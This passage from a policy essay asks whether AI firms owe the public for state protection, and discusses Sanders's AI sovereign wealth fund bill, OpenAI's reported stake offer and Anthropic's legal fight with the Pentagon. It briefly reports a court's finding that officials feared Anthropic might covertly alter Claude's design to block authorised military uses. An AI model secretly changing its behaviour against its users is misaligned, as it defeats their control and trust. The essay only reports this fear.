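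The benefit principle of taxation applies more directly to money. It holds that people should pay tax according to what they gain from the state. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that people should contribute in proportion to "the revenue which they respectively enjoy under the protection of the state". By that standard, a company with more revenue to protect should pay more, whether or not it asked for protection.

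It is hard to decide what to compare the firm's position with when measuring its benefit from the state. In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), the philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel point out that without government there would be no secure property, enforceable contracts or stable currency. If the comparison is with a world without government, nearly all of Nvidia's value is a benefit from the state, but so is nearly all of a bakery's, and the size of the benefit cannot show what either should pay. Murphy and Nagel conclude that nobody has a moral right to their income before tax, because the legal system that creates property includes taxes. Officials should therefore ask whether the whole system of property and taxes is just.

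If they are right, an AI firm cannot object that a tax takes what was already its own. But the case for taxing AI firms does not depend on the protection argument either, since a just system might tax AI profits heavily even if the government had never protected any chips. The thought experiment makes a narrower and more useful comparison by removing one protection at a time. It isolates a real benefit to some firms, but that benefit is too uncertain to calculate exactly what they owe.

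### Taxes, motives and other contributors

A firm could most simply reply that it has already paid through its taxes. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, the tax on Nvidia's operating income of $130.4 billion would be about $27 billion, more than a hundred times BIS's budget. If protection raises a company's profits, its tax bill rises automatically. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, compares this to part-ownership, because the government also shares in losses when a company deducts them from later taxable profits.

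This is a strong reply for Nvidia but a weaker one for an AI lab that spends more than it earns while it grows, and so pays little or no corporate income tax. Some labs want to reduce the industry's taxes further. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025) criticises OpenAI for asking the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to data centres and parts for the electricity grid. A company that seeks special tax relief has a weaker claim that its taxes already cover what it owes for protection.

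Firms can also say that the government acts for its own reasons. BIS did not restrict chips to benefit Anthropic, and people cannot usually charge for the side effects of what they do. But officials deliberately exempted American cloud firms from the new licence requirement for five countries, and Microsoft and Amazon had earlier favoured a similar exemption in the GAIN AI Act. When a company asks for a specific advantage and gets it, the government has good reason to attach conditions, such as a duty to verify where the chips are.

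Chipmakers have a different complaint, because export controls harm them. If firms owe the public for what they gain from a policy, their losses from the same policy should reduce what they owe. The government's 25% charge on H200s bound for China is therefore especially hard to defend as payment for protection, since it falls on Nvidia, which has already lost Chinese sales to the controls. Nvidia does benefit from the defence of Taiwan, but the charge has no connection to that benefit.

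Another objection is that the police protect everyone's property. A baker can report a stolen oven without giving the city shares in the bakery. This seems right for ordinary theft law, which the state owes to all its residents on equal terms. A special claim on AI firms requires a special benefit, such as a licensing exemption or a classified warning. The defence of Taiwan is not such a benefit, because phone makers, carmakers and hospitals also depend on the island's chips.

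People outside the United States also contribute. Dutch and Japanese firms give up sales of chipmaking machines, and Malaysia may lose investment in data centres. Taiwan's taxpayers and conscripts bear much of the burden of defending the factories. If contributions create claims, these publics have claims too, and an American fund that pays only Americans would leave them out. Their governments could ask for something more useful than dividends, such as reliable access to chips and models.

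### Money, ownership, service and a say

Even a firm that owes something does not owe whatever the government asks for. The public might claim money, shares in the firm, work for the state, or a say in how the firm behaves, and each claim needs its own justification.

Money is the easiest public contribution to match to a benefit. Israel's innovation agency, for instance, gives companies grants and recovers its investment through royalties on their revenue. Security Boulevard's *Senator Sanders Wants to Own AI Companies* (2026) recommends this model as an alternative to public ownership. The model works because both sides know the size of the grant and agree to the terms beforehand, but neither is true of chip protection.

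Shares give the public part of everything a company earns, including profits that have nothing to do with protection. A 50% stake would match the benefit of protection only if protection doubled the firm's value. The case for shares is stronger when the government has put a known sum of money at risk. When Congress was considering $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, The National Interest's *Bernie Sanders is Right* (2022) argued that taxpayers deserved shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later) in return from the chipmakers that received it.

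A demand for service goes further, because it directs the work of a company and its employees. People who owe taxes for the fire service do not have to let firefighters drive their cars. The state may need the power to demand service in an emergency, but that need would justify the power, rather than any unpaid debt.

The state can also regulate firms that owe it nothing. It regulates drugs and aircraft because they can kill people, whether or not it has ever helped their makers. Sitaraman and Pascal's *The National Security Case for Public AI* starts from the government's reliance on a few technology companies, rather than their reliance on the government. Their example is Elon Musk's control of Starlink, the satellite network that Ukraine's forces used. They want the government to own some computing power and models, and to regulate private AI firms rather like utilities. Regulation could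 require firms to serve all customers on equal terms, or stop one company from being a chipmaker, a cloud firm and an AI lab at once. These rules would apply because of the firms' power, so they would be just as reasonable if the firms owed nothing.

### Sanders's bill for a 50% stake

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would impose a tax that companies pay in newly issued shares, leaving the government with half of each company. A firm with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund, halving its existing owners' stake. If the firm later issued more shares, it would owe the fund an equal number.

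The bill covers any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It therefore treats chipmakers, cloud firms and AI labs alike. Anyone who argues that firms owe something for protection would have to distinguish between them, because export controls help some and hurt others.

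The bill does not use that argument. None of its ten findings mentions export controls, national defence or the theft of chips or chip secrets. The only theft they allege is that of other people's creative work by a few "oligarchs". The findings describe AI as a public resource that gets its value from "humanity's collective intelligence", including books, songs, computer code and research. They also cite public funds such as Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil revenue. Sanders made the same case in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. His claim would be equally strong if the United States had no export controls. It also has its own problem with foreign contributors, since much of the world's writing and code comes from people who would get nothing from the fund.

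Sanders seeks money, ownership and a say in AI firms' conduct, but not service to the state. His office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. A 5% annual payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 per American. The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the cash would have to come mainly from dividends. Fast-growing companies usually pay small dividends or none, which makes the early payments doubtful.

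A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose company directors, who could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profits. That is far more control than a benefit from chip protection could justify, so the case for it has to rest on the dangers of AI or on democratic control of a powerful industry.

Security Boulevard objects that the bill would force an enormous disclosure of intelligence. Government directors would see commercial secrets, which would give spies more people to approach. But the bill does not require the commission to publish those secrets, and it exempts confidential information that could affect a company's share price from the annual reports on the directors' work.

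### OpenAI's reported offer of 5%

Two weeks after Sanders introduced his bill, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake and had proposed that other AI firms do the same. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, which relied on two people familiar with the talks (*OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). Trump had already said he was exploring ways to give the public a stake. He wanted an arrangement in which "the American people can benefit from the success of AI" (quoted in Slashdot). This reason for sharing wealth does not depend on the protection of chips.

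The government took its stake in the chipmaker Intel in return for money left over from earlier subsidies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* contrasts Intel, which was arguably struggling, with the leading AI firms, which are not. OpenAI would hand over shares without an obvious payment in return.

OpenAI might hope that a government stake, even one that looks like a repayment to the public, would win it official favour. Days before the report, the administration had persuaded the company to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Kalash calls a small state holding "political insurance" and thinks it could cost a firm less than harsh regulation or a forced break-up. He also warns that a government with shares in a company may be slower to investigate it.

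Kalash's remedy is to put the shares in a separate public fund with little or no voting power, and to rule out special treatment in contracts, competition cases or safety rules. With those limits, a voluntary 5% stake would be a reasonable way to share AI profits. But nobody has shown that OpenAI owes 5% for protection, and the figure does not seem to come from a calculation of what it owes.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

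Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed over what the company should provide to the military and who should control how its models were used. Anthropic already supplied Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and other military work, but its contracts ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such language, and Amodei refused. Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Anthropic rents computing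 power from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all have military contracts, so a ban that broad could have ruined it.

The Pentagon's best argument is about democracy. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, asked, "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. A supplier that disagrees with its customer is also a practical worry, because officers need to know that their software will work during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses.

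Amodei argued that current models are not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and he offered to help improve their reliability. He also argued that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI can do. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He acknowledged that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and promised to help it switch. He also noted that the Pentagon's threats were contradictory because they treated Claude as both a security risk and essential to national security.

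Critics of the Pentagon dispute its appeal to democracy. Birchtree, a technology blog, notes that Congress had passed no law on military uses of AI, so the demand came from the executive alone. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy also wants Congress to set the limits. She quotes a defence official who said the government would "make sure they pay a price for forcing our hand like this", which sounds more like punishment than a security finding. OpenAI soon announced a Pentagon deal that it said included limits on the same two uses.

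Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, as Lawfare explains, and the courts have disagreed. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a federal judge in California found in August that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation". The judge described the record of the government's evidence as "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

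On September 25 an appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law. The majority found that officials had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent military uses that they considered authorised (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.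 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it.

As the judges described it, the Pentagon's case was about the security of military systems, not a debt Anthropic owed for protection. Such a debt would not have helped the case much. Anthropic probably has a stronger duty of fair play than most labs because it asked for export controls, but that duty is to follow rules that also bind others. Hegseth's demand was a contract term that the company could lawfully refuse. Like any customer, the Pentagon was entitled to stop buying Claude for its own systems. Banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic was a penalty and needed a much better justification.

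### Ben Thompson on private firms and state power

Ben Thompson takes a harsher view of the dispute that does not depend on anyone owing anything. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he argues that laws and rights ultimately rest on someone's ability to enforce them. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson reasons that if AI is that powerful, a company that controls it could come to rival the US military, and no state would tolerate that. He concludes that the government will destroy Anthropic or remove Amodei unless the company accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about military use to Congress and the President.

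Many readers took this as an endorsement of the government's conduct. Thompson later told TBPN, a technology talk show, that he was predicting what governments would do, not approving of it. The prediction is plausible, since the government did try to hurt Anthropic and would have more reason to if AI were more powerful. But a court ruled against the government, so force alone has not settled the matter.

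Thompson also contrasted AI with the first atomic bombs, which the government paid for and controlled from the start. AI companies need hundreds of billions of dollars a year for chips and data centres, far more than they earn from government contracts, so they have to sell to everyone. This weakens any claim that the state owns AI because it paid for its development, and leaves protection as one of the few special contributions the state could cite.

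Thompson's argument cannot fill that gap. Hart later observed in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a man who handed his money to a gunman was obliged to do it but had no obligation to. Similarly, a threat explains why a company gives in, but it does not show that the company owed anything. Thompson himself preferred that Congress pass a law on digital surveillance and that Anthropic sell to the government under it.
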